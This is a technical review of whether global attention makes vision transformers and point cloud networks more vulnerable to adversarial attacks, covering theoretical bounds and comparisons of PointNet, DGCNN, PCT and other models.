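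The measured attention distances are limited evidence about attacks because they are averages over ordinary images. A head may be local on those images because nearby keys match its queries best. An attacker who alters a square also alters its key, and distant tokens may then give that square far more weight than they would if it were unaltered. In Swin, tokens outside the square's window cannot attend to it within a layer. A ViT's architecture has no such restriction, so the weight the altered square can gain depends on how far the attacker can raise its scores.

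## How much one token can change the others

The argument's second step is that changing one element of the input can alter every feature. This is always true in global attention because softmax gives every token some weight, but the change may be tiny. How much the other tokens' features change depends on the attention weights, which an attacker may be able to raise.

### Two routes of influence

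One attention head's output for token i is the weighted average

oᵢ = Σⱼ pᵢⱼ vⱼ,

where vⱼ is token j's value and pᵢⱼ is the attention weight that token i gives it. Suppose an attacker slightly changes another token, j. Its value changes by Δvⱼ. Its key changes too, which changes token i's score for it by Δsᵢⱼ. Softmax then raises or lowers token j's weight by pᵢⱼ(1 − pᵢⱼ)Δsᵢⱼ, and the other tokens lose or gain in proportion to their own weights. In total, the output changes by about

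Δoᵢ ≈ pᵢⱼ Δvⱼ + pᵢⱼ (vⱼ − oᵢ) Δsᵢⱼ.

The attacker can change what token j contributes, through the Δvⱼ term (the value route), or how much it contributes, through the Δsᵢⱼ term (the weight route). The weight route moves the output towards or away from vⱼ, and has no effect if vⱼ already equals the average. Both terms contain pᵢⱼ, so a small change to a token with little weight has little effect by either route.

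*How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) gives the full derivative, which has one more term because changing a token also changes its query. The new query changes every attention weight in that token's own update but none in the updates of other tokens.

Lovisotto and colleagues compared the two routes on a natural image. In most layers of the vision transformers they tested, the gradient through the attention weights was typically about a twentieth of the gradient through the values. PGD follows the gradient, so it works mainly through the values. But a gradient describes only the effect of small changes, and the weight route can become much stronger when the change is large.

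### An example with 197 tokens

In a ViT with 197 tokens that all have equal scores, each token has a weight of 1/197, or 0.5%. If an attacker moves one token's value by a distance of 1, every output moves by 0.005.

Now suppose the attacker raises that token's score above the others by s. Its weight becomes eˢ/(eˢ + 196):

| Lead in score | Attention weight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 1.4% |
| 3 | 9.3% |
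| 5 | 43% |
| 7 | 85% |
| 9.9 | 99% |

For the token to reach 99% of the weight, eˢ must equal 99 × 196 = 19,404, so its lead s must be about 9.9. The first unit of lead adds less than one percentage point of weight, whereas going from 5 to 6 adds 24, so the gradient at the starting point is a poor guide to the weight route. The two routes also reinforce each other, because once the token has 99% of the weight, moving its value by 1 moves every output by 0.99.

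When attention weights are even, a wider field spreads a token's influence over more outputs without increasing the total, as in the earlier example with 100 inputs. The token's shares add up to 1 whether it contributes to nine outputs, as in local attention over a 3 × 3 neighbourhood, or to all 197.

If an attacker makes one token capture 99% of the attention weight everywhere it can reach, its shares add up to 8.9 in local attention over nine tokens and 195 in global attention over 197. The wider field therefore raises one token's maximum influence about 22-fold, but the attacker has to change the attention scores enough to reach that maximum. The extra tokens hardly protect the model, because the score lead needed for 99% grows only with the logarithm of the number of tokens. The required lead is 6.7 for nine tokens, 9.9 for 197 and 11.5 for a point cloud of 1,024.

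### What an attacker needs to capture attention

In the base ViT, each head's queries and keys have 64 components, and the attention score between a query and a key is their dot product divided by 8. If the components are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, a typical query or key has length 8 and a typical score has a magnitude of about 1. A key that points in the same direction as a query of length 8 gets a score equal to the key's length. Such a key with length 10, a quarter longer than usual, would get nearly all the attention of the token that the query belongs to.

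But the other tokens' queries would point in unrelated directions, so their scores for this key would mostly be between −2.5 and 2.5. To capture all the queries with one key, the attacker needs them to point in similar directions.

To study when this happens, Lovisotto and colleagues drew tokens from a normal distribution and let an attacker shift each component of one token by at most ε. The attack succeeded if at least 95% of queries gave that token 99% or more of their attention. The attacker needed a smaller ε when the query and key matrices had larger weights, when the tokens had more components, and when the tokens' mean was further from zero. A mean far from zero gathers the queries in one cluster and the keys in another, so moving a single key towards the queries can draw the attention of almost all of them.

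Trained vision transformers often meet these conditions. Their tokens usually have a nonzero mean when they enter attention, and training enlarges the query and key matrices. Lovisotto and colleagues measured the largest singular value of the two matrices' product, which is the most it can stretch a vector. It was about 0.8 in the first layer of an untrained base ViT and 61 after training. In DeiT-B, a ViT of the same size with a different training recipe, it was 175. These models are therefore open to capture in principle, and Lovisotto and colleagues built patches that achieve it in trained models. An attacker limited to small pixel changes might not be able to move a key far enough for capture.

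### When one token's effect shrinks with input length

Some theoretical work suggests otherwise. Hahn (2019) proved in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* that replacing one input symbol other than the last changes a transformer's output by at most a constant divided by n, the number of tokens. The output here is the last token's final vector.

The proof keeps the number of layers and the model's weights fixed as the input grows, so all scores stay between some −A and A. The largest possible attention weight is then

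eᴬ / (eᴬ + (n − 1)e⁻ᴬ) ≤ e²ᴬ/(n − 1).

In one layer, a changed token can therefore move each of the others by an amount of order 1/n. Hahn shows that later layers preserve this rate. The proof tracks only the effect of changes in the value vectors, and not changes in the attention weights. Since a weight can't exceed e²ᴬ/(n − 1), it can't change by more than that either, so including these changes increases the constant but leaves the rate the same.

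The result protects a real model only if the constant is small enough. With 197 tokens and A = 1, no token can have more than 4% of the weight. With A = 5, one token can have 99%, and e²ᴬ/(n − 1) falls below 1% only above about 2.2 million tokens. Hahn wanted to show that transformers fail on certain tasks when the input is long enough, and noted that the result may not limit practical models. The same kind of proof works for convolutions followed by average pooling, so the 1/n rate doesn't distinguish attention from convolution.

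Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, point out that such bounds make transformers look weaker than they are. Transformers easily learn to report whether a string of 0s and 1s starts with a 1, although the answer depends entirely on one token. There are two known ways around the bound. One is to multiply the attention scores by a factor that grows with the input length n. If the factor is ln n, a token that originally scored 2 higher than every other token gets n² times the weight of each after softmax, which is more than all the others combined. The other is layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector to a standard size and can magnify a difference that averaging has made small.

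### Lipschitz constants

A function is Lipschitz continuous if there is a number K such that changing the input by some distance never changes the output by more than K times that distance. The smallest such K is the Lipschitz constant. If K is 2, an attacker who changes the input by 0.1 can change the output by at most 0.2. A small constant therefore guarantees some robustness, but a large one doesn't mean that an attack will succeed.

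*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proved that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if tokens can be arbitrarily large. The proof uses a token at zero, which gives equal attention to all tokens. Suppose three tokens are the numbers 0, 10 and −10, and each score is the product of two tokens. The output for the token at 0 is the average, 0. If that token moves to 0.1, its scores become 0.01, 1 and −1, and its output rises to 5.8. The output's slope at 0 is 67, and moving the other two tokens to 100 and −100 raises it to about 6,667.

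This result offers little support for the argument about global attention. The jump occurs in the changed token's own update, through its query. One token's effect on another can also grow without limit, for instance when a third token attends equally to two tokens with very different values. But that example needs only three tokens, so local attention has the same problem. Kim and colleagues also designed a version of global attention that compares tokens by distance instead of by dot product. Its Lipschitz constant is finite for any fixed number of tokens, so the unlimited slope comes from the dot product rather than the receptive field.

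Real transformers also normalise tokens before or after each attention layer, which limits their length. If no token is longer than R, standard attention has a finite constant, and Castin and colleagues proved that it grows at most in proportion to √n. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, later tightened the bound to

K ≤ √n · ‖V‖ (1 + 2‖A‖R²),

where V is the value matrix, A combines the query and key matrices, and the double bars denote the largest singular value. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, likewise reports √n growth for bounded tokens and no finite constant for unbounded ones.

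The √n arises when every token attends only to the same token. Moving that token's value by 1 then moves all n outputs by 1 each, and their combined Euclidean length is √n, or 14 for 197 tokens. If the attention weights are even, each output moves by 1/n and the combined length is 1/√n, or 0.07. Castin and colleagues proved that the worst case grows as fast as √n for any realistic number of tokens. With V equal to the identity matrix, some inputs have a Lipschitz constant of at least √(n − 1)/2, which is 7 for 197 tokens. When all the tokens are identical, the constant is 1 regardless of n.

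The constant grew more slowly on ordinary text. Castin and colleagues measured it in attention layers of the language models BERT and GPT-2, near passages of up to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles. It grew roughly as n¹ᐟ⁴, so it doubled when the number of tokens increased 16-fold. For inputs built as a worst case, with one token far from a cluster of identical ones, it grew as √n. But in the trained GPT-2, growth on real text could exceed √n, apparently because longer passages had larger tokens after normalisation.

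All these figures measure a change by its combined length over all the tokens. In a norm-bounded attack, the limit instead applies to each part of the input separately. If each token can move by at most ε, the value route can move each output by at most ‖V‖ε, because each output is an average. Adding the weight route and the query term gives a limit of ‖V‖(1 + 2‖A‖R²)ε, which is the bound above without √n. So for one attention head with tokens of limited length, having more tokens helps an attacker who concentrates a change on one token, but doesn't raise this limit for an attacker who can move them all. The argument's second step therefore applies much better to patches than to small changes spread over the whole image.

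### How the attention pattern matters

Yudin and colleagues also derived a bound for a specific input that depends on its attention weights:

K ≤ ‖V‖ (‖P‖ + 2‖X‖²‖A‖m).

P is the matrix of attention weights and X contains the tokens. The ‖P‖ term bounds the value route, and the m term bounds the changes in the weights. The number m measures how strongly softmax responds to a change in scores in the most responsive row of P. If p₁ and p₂ are a row's two largest weights, its response is at most p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂).

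With 197 equal weights, this comes to 0.005. It is about 0.01 if one token has 99% of the weight, and 0.5 if two tokens have 50% each. Attention is easiest to redirect when two tokens are nearly tied, because a small change in score can determine which one gets more weight.

‖P‖, by contrast, is 1 when all weights are equal and reaches √n when every token attends to the same one. A head captured this way is hard to redirect, but an attacker who controls that one token can change every output through its value vector. Spreading attention evenly keeps both ‖P‖ and m small, but ‖X‖² can grow in proportion to the number of tokens, which may cancel the benefit of a smaller m.

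Yudin and colleagues tested whether the attention pattern affects robustness by training base ViTs with a penalty on m, leaving the receptive field global. On CIFAR-100, a 100-class counterpart of CIFAR-10, the penalty raised robust accuracy from 13.1% to 18.9% under a four-step PGD attack with ε = 4/255, while clean accuracy fell from 91.1% to 88.8%. Under AutoAttack, a stronger attack, robust accuracy rose only from 2.1% to 3.6%, even with half that ε. The attention pattern evidently has some effect on robustness, but controlling it gave these models very little protection against a strong attack.

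### Input dimension

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) refined the weighted-sum argument of Goodfellow and colleagues by replacing the weights with the gradient of the loss. Networks with d input values usually start training with weights proportional in size to 1/√d, to keep the signal from growing or fading between layers. Shifting every value by ε then has a total effect of ε · d · (1/√d) = ε√d, instead of one proportional to d.

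They proved that the same √d law holds at the start of training for a wide class of networks, including fully connected ones and CNNs. In a network with more paths from input to output, the weights on each path are smaller, and the two effects cancel. So for these networks, first-order vulnerability doesn't depend on whether the connections are local or global.

The theorem doesn't cover attention, because it assumes independent random weights and ReLU units. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that average pooling reduces the gradients, since its weights are 1/n instead of about 1/√n. Attention is also a form of averaging, so transformers may not follow the √d law.

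Their experiments tested whether the law still holds after training. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels wide to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained CNNs with equal numbers of parameters on each size. Clean accuracy stayed the same, but the gradients grew as √d and the networks became more vulnerable. Adversarial training with PGD weakened this trend. Strong enough training removed it, but at that strength accuracy had already begun to fall.

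An attacker who controls only part of the image can change only m of its d values. By the same first-order reasoning, shifting each of those m values by ε raises the loss by about εm/√d. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) examines this kind of restriction by varying the number of dimensions in which the attacker can alter a 224-pixel image.

### Measured sensitivity

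Random changes to a single token affect trained transformers less than several other trained architectures. Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, added random noise to one image square at a time and recorded how often the prediction changed. Vision transformers were less sensitive than CNNs and two other kinds of image network. On text, transformers were less sensitive than LSTMs, an older type of network that reads tokens one at a time. The LSTMs were most sensitive to recent tokens, whereas the transformers were about equally sensitive to tokens at every position.

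The gap between architectures narrowed when Vasudeva and colleagues added noise to the whole input. That fits the idea that averaging dilutes a change to one token more than a change to all of them. Lower sensitivity was also associated with better accuracy on images with blur, noise and other common corruptions, and training transformers to be less sensitive improved that accuracy further.

Hahn and Rofin attribute the low sensitivity to how transformers learn. A transformer can represent a highly sensitive function, but on long inputs tiny changes to its weights tend to make the function much less sensitive, so training rarely settles there. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves a related result for random weights. For long enough inputs of 0s and 1s, a random transformer almost surely has at least one input on which flipping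 any single bit leaves the output unchanged. The theory also predicts that transformers can't learn to report a string's first bit, but they do learn this at practical lengths.

A function can have low average sensitivity and still be extremely vulnerable on particular inputs. For example, suppose a function of 197 bits outputs 1 if any bit is 1, and 0 otherwise. Flipping one bit of a random input almost never changes the output, because many other bits are 1, but flipping any bit of the all-zero input does. An attacker looks for the most harmful change, which random noise almost never produces. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) also criticises average sensitivity and proposes noise stability instead, which measures how well a function's output withstands random noise on all its inputs at once. This measure also describes the effect of typical noise rather than that of an attack.

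### Whether spreading attention protects a model

To argue for spreading attention, Nafez and colleagues derive how much an attacker must change the tokens to change a layer's outputs by a target amount R. If the attention weights S stay fixed and the value matrix is ignored, the tokens must change by R times S⁺, the pseudo-inverse of S, which exists for every matrix and substitutes for the inverse. They then correct for the change in the weights and conclude that the size of the required change is at most λ times the size of the corrected target, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of S⁺. The largest eigenvalue of S is 1, so they reason that λ is at least 1. It is exactly 1 when each token attends only to itself, so they expect spread-out attention to require larger changes.

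A case with two tokens shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose each token gives 51% of its attention to itself and 49% to the other. An attacker must move the values by 50 to move the two outputs by 1 in opposite directions, and λ is 50. But moving the values by 1 is enough to move both outputs by 1 in the same direction, and the attacker can choose to do that instead. If the weights are exactly 50% each, the outputs can't move apart at all, and λ drops to 1, its value when each token attends only to itself. So λ doesn't reliably increase as attention spreads, and a large λ applies only to the attacker's hardest target. The correction for the weights also depends on the change that the equation is supposed to determine.

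Nafez and colleagues also measured attention degree, which they define as the average number of tokens that each output attends to. They divided brain scans into five groups by attention degree in the last layer and compared how much a PGD attack reduced the model's ability to locate anomalies in each group. The reduction was smaller in groups with a higher attention degree, both for a model with ordinary training and for one with adversarial training. The adversarially trained model had higher attention degrees overall.

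Within each model, all five groups shared the same weights and the same global receptive field, so the trend can't come from differences in architecture. For these scans, wider attention went with a smaller loss under attack, which counts against the idea that spreading attention always adds fragility. But the scans may differ in other ways. A large, clear tumour, for example, might both draw attention from many tokens and be harder to hide. Five group averages can't separate these explanations. The experiment in which Nafez and colleagues changed the attention through training is better evidence of cause, although the added training term may have affected more than the attention weights.

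## Point cloud models

The claim about attention is based on an experiment in which Sun and colleagues attacked PointNet, the neighbourhood-based DGCNN and the transformer PCT. DGCNN was the most robust, which fits their argument. But PointNet, which mixes points the least, often did worst, and DGCNN's lead over PCT shrank or disappeared under several other attacks.

### The main experiment

Most of the tests used ModelNet40, a collection of computer-designed objects in 40 classes. ModelNet10 has ten classes, and ScanObjectNN has 15 classes of objects scanned in real rooms, with background clutter and gaps. Sun and colleagues sampled 1,024 points from each object and scaled the cloud to fit a cube from −1 to 1 along each axis. Their main attack can shift every point by up to ε = 0.05 along each axis, which is 2.5% of the cube's width. They chose this limit because people can only just recognise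 objects distorted that much. They trained the networks against 7-step PGD and tested them against 200-step PGD.

After ordinary training, none of the three networks had a robust accuracy above 3.2% on ModelNet40. The comparison is therefore mostly about how well each network responds to adversarial training. With it, the results were as follows (clean accuracy first, then robust accuracy):

| Dataset | PointNet | DGCNN | PCT |
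|---|---|---|---|
| ModelNet40 | 87.7% / 37.9% | 90.6% / 62.0% | 89.7% / 49.1% |
| ModelNet10 | 96.6% / 79.7% | 98.1% / 86.3% | 97.4% / 80.0% |
| ScanObjectNN | 69.9% / 23.7% | 74.4% / 30.9% | 72.4% / 20.5% |

DGCNN's robust accuracy on ModelNet40 is 12.9 percentage points higher than PCT's. Clean accuracy doesn't explain the gap, since the two models are less than one point apart on that measure. Luck doesn't explain it either, since DGCNN averaged 61.7% robust accuracy and PCT 48.9% when Sun and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds. DGCNN also kept its lead under several other gradient attacks, including the self-adjusting PGD from AutoAttack.

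These figures already include some adjustments to the training. With each network's default settings, robust accuracy on ModelNet40 was 33.6% for PointNet, 58.7% for DGCNN and 44.2% for PCT. Sun and colleagues then lowered the learning rate in steps instead of smoothly and removed PointNet's T-Nets. In PCT, they used neighbourhood layers like DGCNN's in place of a procedure that picks widely spaced anchor points and groups the other points around them. Each PGD step moves the points, so that procedure kept picking different anchors, which disrupted adversarial training.

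Together, the adjustments raised robust accuracy by 4.3 percentage points for PointNet, 3.3 for DGCNN and 4.9 for PCT. PCT's gain is more than a third of its remaining gap to DGCNN and involved no change to the attention layers.

### Pre-training on other tasks

Sun and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether self-supervised learning improves robustness. In self-supervised learning, a network learns from labels that a program can generate from the data, without human annotation. They used three tasks:

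- **Rotation:** the program turns the object to one of 6 or 18 set orientations, and the network predicts which.
- **Jigsaw:** the program cuts the cube into 27 or 64 cells and shuffles them, and the network predicts which cell each point came from.
- **Autoencoding:** the network compresses the cloud into a short list of numbers, from which a second network rebuilds it.

Each network was pre-trained on one task, with or without attacks, and then adversarially trained on classification. The best single-task results on ModelNet40 were 52.1% for PointNet, 67.4% for DGCNN and 51.3% for PCT, all with jigsaw as the pre-training task.

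PointNet gained 14.2 percentage points and overtook PCT, which gained 2.2. So PCT's 11-point advantage over PointNet in the first experiment depended on how the networks were trained. The order changed again on ScanObjectNN, where the best results were 41.3% for DGCNN, 28.7% for PCT and 25.5% for PointNet.

Sun and colleagues think the jigsaw task helps because networks learn to recognise local surface patterns from it. That can't fully explain the result for PointNet, because each of its features depends on a single point until the final pooling and so can't describe a neighbourhood. Rotation and autoencoding, which they associate with global features, also raised PointNet's robust accuracy, to as much as 48.3% and 50.0% respectively.

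Combining the predictions of models pre-trained on different tasks helped PCT more than PointNet or DGCNN. PCT's robust accuracy rose to 57.9%, compared with 53.5% for PointNet and 69.4% for DGCNN. Attacks on a model pre-trained on one task often failed against a model pre-trained on another, so the same architecture can have different weaknesses depending on its training.

### Training on two tasks at once

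PCT became less robust when it learned classification together with a self-supervised rotation or jigsaw task. On ModelNet40, its robust accuracy fell from 49.1% to 42.9–44.3% with rotation and to 40.9–43.1% with jigsaw. DGCNN stayed within 1.3 percentage points of its original result, and PointNet improved. Autoencoding, a self-supervised task that leaves the input cloud unchanged, made almost no difference to PCT.

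Sun and colleagues attribute the losses to the large difference in coordinates between ordinary clouds and rotated or shuffled ones. They suggest that PCT's global receptive field makes the interference worse. This is possible, but the losses show a problem with learning two tasks together, not that an attacker exploited the connections between distant points. PCT also lost up to 6.2 percentage points on ModelNet10 but less than one on ScanObjectNN, although its receptive field was the same on both.

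### Smaller shifts and part labels

DGCNN's advantage over PCT depends strongly on how far the attacker may move the points. Sun and colleagues tested the adversarially trained ModelNet40 networks, without pre-training, at several limits:

| Largest shift (ε) | PointNet | DGCNN | PCT | DGCNN's lead over PCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 63.2% | 80.9% | 78.8% | 2.1 points |
| 0.04 | 46.2% | 70.9% | 61.3% | 9.6 points |
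| 0.05 | 37.9% | 62.0% | 49.1% | 12.9 points |
| 0.06 | 25.1% | 48.9% | 37.2% | 11.7 points |

At the smallest shift, PCT is nearly as robust as DGCNN and much more robust than PointNet. On ScanObjectNN, DGCNN leads PCT by only 0.8 percentage points at ε = 0.02. PCT does slightly worse than PointNet on this dataset at ε = 0.05 but better at 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06, so its last place in the main experiment is specific to one attack size.

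The gap is also small when the networks label the parts of an object, such as the legs and back of a chair. Scores are the average ratio of the overlap between the predicted and true parts to their combined area. After adversarial training, PointNet scored 62.7% under attack, DGCNN 69.5% and PCT 67.8%. Jigsaw pre-training raised these scores to at most 63.1%, 70.3% and 68.4%.

Sun and colleagues attribute the high scores to the dataset, in which all objects face the same way. A point in the lower half of a chair usually belongs to a leg, and moving it by 0.05 rarely changes that. The networks also received the object's class as an input. This test therefore makes all of the architectures harder to attack.

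### Dropping and adding points

Attacks on a limited number of points are a better test of the argument about attention, because they leave most of the input unchanged. Sun and colleagues dropped 100 influential points from each cloud, five at a time. In a separate attack, they added 100 points, each starting near an existing point and then moving by up to 0.05 along each axis. For each attack, they trained networks against that same attack:

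| Attack | Dataset | Training | PointNet | DGCNN | PCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping | ModelNet40 | Ordinary | 66.6% | 75.5% | 72.2% |
| Dropping | ModelNet40 | Adversarial | 88.6% | 93.6% | 91.2% |
| Dropping | ModelNet40 | Best with jigsaw | 89.1% | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| Dropping | ScanObjectNN | Ordinary | 48.5% | 60.9% | 56.1% |
| Dropping | ScanObjectNN | Adversarial | 64.2% | 77.1% | 73.7% |
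| Dropping | ScanObjectNN | Best with jigsaw | 66.3% | 80.7% | 80.1% |
| Adding | ModelNet40 | Ordinary | 78.6% | 65.5% | 52.6% |
| Adding | ModelNet40 | Adversarial | 83.3% | 85.3% | 82.4% |
| Adding | ModelNet40 | Best with jigsaw | 83.4% | 86.6% | 85.1% |
| Adding | ScanObjectNN | Ordinary | 57.6% | 38.0% | 39.6% |
| Adding | ScanObjectNN | Adversarial | 59.4% | 63.5% | 56.8% |
| Adding | ScanObjectNN | Best with jigsaw | 62.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% |

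With jigsaw pre-training, PCT matches DGCNN on ModelNet40 when points are dropped and comes within 0.6 percentage points of it on ScanObjectNN. However, dropping points is a weak attack on these networks. Many did better under attack than on complete clouds because they were trained only on clouds with missing points.

The results for added points after ordinary training best fit the argument about attention. In these attacks, the attacker controls about 9% of the final cloud. On ModelNet40, PointNet is the most robust model and PCT, a transformer, is the least. In PointNet, an added point can't change the features of the other points.

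But PCT is slightly more robust than DGCNN on ScanObjectNN. Adversarial training also reduces the spread between the three networks on ModelNet40 from 26 percentage points to 3. If attention does help this attacker, adversarial training can remove most of the disadvantage without narrowing the receptive field.

### Other explanations for DGCNN's lead

DGCNN and PCT differ most under the attack that shifts every point. Because it shifts every point, this attack can alter every feature in all three networks without attention spreading the changes. Attention might still amplify them, but the experiment didn't measure that.

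PointNet resisted attacks worst on ModelNet40. This also conflicts with the simple argument that wider receptive fields make networks more fragile, under which PointNet should have done best. Sun and colleagues attribute the result to PointNet's lack of local features, which describe how smooth the surface is and can limit the effect of a shifted point.

This suggests another explanation for DGCNN's lead. All of DGCNN's feature layers combine neighbouring points, while the tested PCT has only two such layers before its four attention layers. If neighbourhood features protect a network, PCT should rank between PointNet and DGCNN, as it did on ModelNet40, even if attention does no harm.

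Neighbourhood features don't guarantee robustness either. *APC*, a 2026 paper on defences, tests PointNet++, which groups points around sampled anchors. On ScanObjectNN objects with their background, PointNet++ averaged 48.9% across seven attacks with no defence, compared with 18.4% for DGCNN and 12.0% for PointNet. Both PointNet++ and DGCNN combine neighbouring points, so other parts of the design must account for the 30-point difference between them.

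The training settings also differed. Sun and colleagues trained all three models for 250 passes through the data, but used batches of 128 clouds for PCT and 32 for PointNet and DGCNN, so PCT received about a quarter as many weight updates. PCT's starting learning rate was also lower, at 0.0005 instead of 0.001. These settings may suit PCT, but without matched runs nobody can tell how much of the gap they cause.

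A proper control would remove PCT's attention layers, or restrict them to neighbourhoods, and repeat the adversarial training. Sun and colleagues did not run such a control. Their closest experiment removed the T-Net from PointNet, which raised average robust accuracy from 34.1% to 37.9% and barely changed clean accuracy. Results varied widely between runs, with variances of 5.6 and 3.8, or standard deviations of about 2.4 and 1.9 percentage points.

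This supports the argument somewhat, since removing an early global influence appears to have helped. But a T-Net applies the same matrix to every point, while attention computes a separate average for each, so this experiment can't show how PCT would perform without attention.

### Changing only the pooling

An earlier experiment changed how PointNet combines its points while keeping the rest of the network. Sun, Koenig and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks*, replaced the final pooling step and trained each version adversarially on ModelNet40. Every version draws on all the points, so the theoretical receptive field of the output is the same. Again the test was 200-step PGD with ε = 0.05:

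| Pooling method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Largest value of each feature | 80.5% | 16.1% |
| Median | 84.6% | 7.5% |
| Sum | 76.3% | 25.1% |
| Attention (three versions) | 73.5–75.1% | 22.1–25.4% |
| Sorting (two existing versions) | 79.8–82.8% | 29.8–30.1% |
| DeepSym, a deeper sorting method | 82.7% | 33.6% |

The attention versions were more robust than the usual PointNet, which keeps each feature's largest value, but less accurate on clean inputs. They did about as well as versions that used simple sums. Sorting each feature's values before combining them gave better results on both measures. The best version had more than twice the robust accuracy of the usual PointNet.

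Sun, Koenig and colleagues argue that max pooling makes adversarial training less effective. It keeps only the largest value of each feature, so only one of the 1,024 points receives a gradient for that feature. PointNet's weakness may therefore come more from this limit on adversarial training than from the width of any receptive field.

The robust accuracies are lower than in the 2021 experiment partly because this training rotated the objects at random, and they rose when the researchers left out the rotations. The experiment also tests only part of what PCT does, because attention here combines point features that have already been computed, so it can't carry changes in one point into another point's features.

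### Attacks transferred from another network

Ji and colleagues compared DGCNN and PCT under black-box attacks. The attacker optimised each altered cloud against a separate PointNet, then used it on eight kinds of network trained on ModelNet40. Nine of the 11 attacks shifted points by up to 0.16, one added 100 points and one removed 200.

Without a defence, DGCNN averaged 67.9% across the 11 attacks and PCT 68.1%. PointNet averaged 58.2%, but the attacks targeted its architecture. Although DGCNN and PCT had similar averages, they differed widely on some attacks. PCT scored 32.3% to DGCNN's 19.0% under PGD, but 41.1% to DGCNN's 51.0% under an attack that moves points along the object's surface.

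The order also changes with the defence:

| Defence | DGCNN | PCT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.9% | 68.1% |
| Removing outlying points | 72.7% | 76.2% |
| Reconstructing the shape | 78.4% | 78.6% |
| Both, plus training on several attacks | 83.7% | 79.8% |

PCT's lower score with the combined defence largely reflects a drop in its clean accuracy, to 83.3% compared with 88.0% for DGCNN.

The published results also include a much larger gap, but it looks like a misprint. When training on several attacks was the only defence, the listed accuracy under PGD is 81.4% for DGCNN and 46.0% for PCT. For PCT and the three networks listed after it, however, the results under two other attacks are identical, to two decimal places, to those for the shape-reconstruction defence. Eight such matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence, so these rows can't support any conclusion about PCT.

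The defended results also assume that the attacker doesn't know about the defence. Sun, Koenig and colleagues tested a defence that removes outliers and then fills in extra points. Accuracy was 84.5% under an attack on the classifier alone but zero when the attacker accounted for the whole defence.

### Point Transformer and Mamba3D

Later transfer tests include Point Transformer, which uses local attention. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attacks via Medial Axis Transform*, optimised attacks against DGCNN and tried them on PCT, Point Transformer and Mamba3D. A Mamba network doesn't use self-attention. It reads the tokens in sequence and carries information forward in an internal state. With shifts of up to 0.18, the attacks fooled the networks this often:

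| Attack | PCT | Point Transformer | Mamba3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPC | 12.5% | 15.9% | 52.2% |
| AOF | 8.9% | 12.0% | 43.9% |
| PF-Attack | 11.0% | 12.1% | 33.7% |
| MAT-Adv, the researchers' own attack | 21.8% | 16.4% | 60.1% |

PCT resisted three of the four attacks better than Point Transformer, and it did better on the same three when the limit rose to 0.45. If local attention were always safer, one would expect the opposite, but the two networks differ in more than their attention. The results also depend on how closely each network's weaknesses resemble DGCNN's, because the attacks came from DGCNN.

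Mamba3D did far worse than either transformer, so a network without self-attention can still be very vulnerable to these attacks. One possible reason is that Mamba3D is sensitive to the order in which it reads the points. A point cloud has no natural order, and *Mantis* (2026) reports that pre-trained Mamba networks can give different features and predictions when the order changes, especially on the hardest version of ScanObjectNN. The paper examines this as a problem of accuracy and noise, so the link to attacks is a guess.

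The weakness doesn't extend to every Mamba network. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds from a Compact Subspace Perspective*, tested PointMamba with attacks optimised against PointNet. Of six existing attacks with shifts of up to 0.18, five fooled PointMamba less often than both DGCNN and PCT on ScanObjectNN, and three did so on ModelNet40.

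In the same tests, neither DGCNN nor PCT was consistently more robust. Four of the six attacks fooled PCT less often than DGCNN on ModelNet40, but five of the six fooled it more often on ScanObjectNN. For example, AdvPC fooled PCT 16.3% of the time and DGCNN 22.4% of the time on ModelNet40, but on ScanObjectNN it fooled PCT 49.8% of the time and DGCNN 36.4%.

### Random corruption

Several benchmarks measure how networks cope with damage that no attacker has optimised, such as sensor noise and missing regions. Wang and colleagues report the following accuracies on a corrupted version of ModelNet40, averaged over five levels of severity:

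| Corruption | PointNet | DGCNN | PCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shifts of all points | 79.7% | 68.4% | 72.5% |
| Points missing at random | 87.6% | 75.2% | 86.9% |
| Clusters of points missing | 77.8% | 79.3% | 79.3% |
| Extra points at random positions | 12.1% | 70.5% | 77.0% |
| Extra clusters of points near the surface | 56.2% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| Average, including scaling and rotation | 65.8% | 76.4% | 78.1% |

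PCT does slightly better than DGCNN on average but much worse when clusters of extra points are added near the surface. Global attention might give a concentrated disturbance more influence, but PCT does better than DGCNN when the extra points are scattered at random.

PointNet's results show why tests with random corruption can't replace tests with attacks. PointNet is the most robust of the three to random shifts, yet after adversarial training it was the least robust to optimised shifts on the same objects. Adding random points reduces its accuracy to 12.1%, but after ordinary training it was more robust than the other two to points added by an attacker. Random points can lie far outside the object, where they may supply the largest values of many features, whereas the attacker's points had to stay close to it.

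Wang and colleagues also think point cloud transformers are fragile because they rely on a few local patterns, such as table legs or aeroplane wings, and fail when those parts are damaged. This is almost the reverse of the argument that global attention makes transformers fragile. Their method makes the model ignore its most influential tokens more often during training, so that it learns to use more of the object. Average error under corruption, measured relative to DGCNN's, fell from 76.2% to 72.2%.

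The method also improved accuracy under attack. When an attacker removed 200 points, accuracy was 76.8% with the method and 69.5% without a defence. Under an attack that shifts points, the method raised accuracy from zero to 74.3%. Such a large gain without adversarial training deserves caution, because the attacker may have optimised the changes against the undefended model and never adapted them to the defended one.

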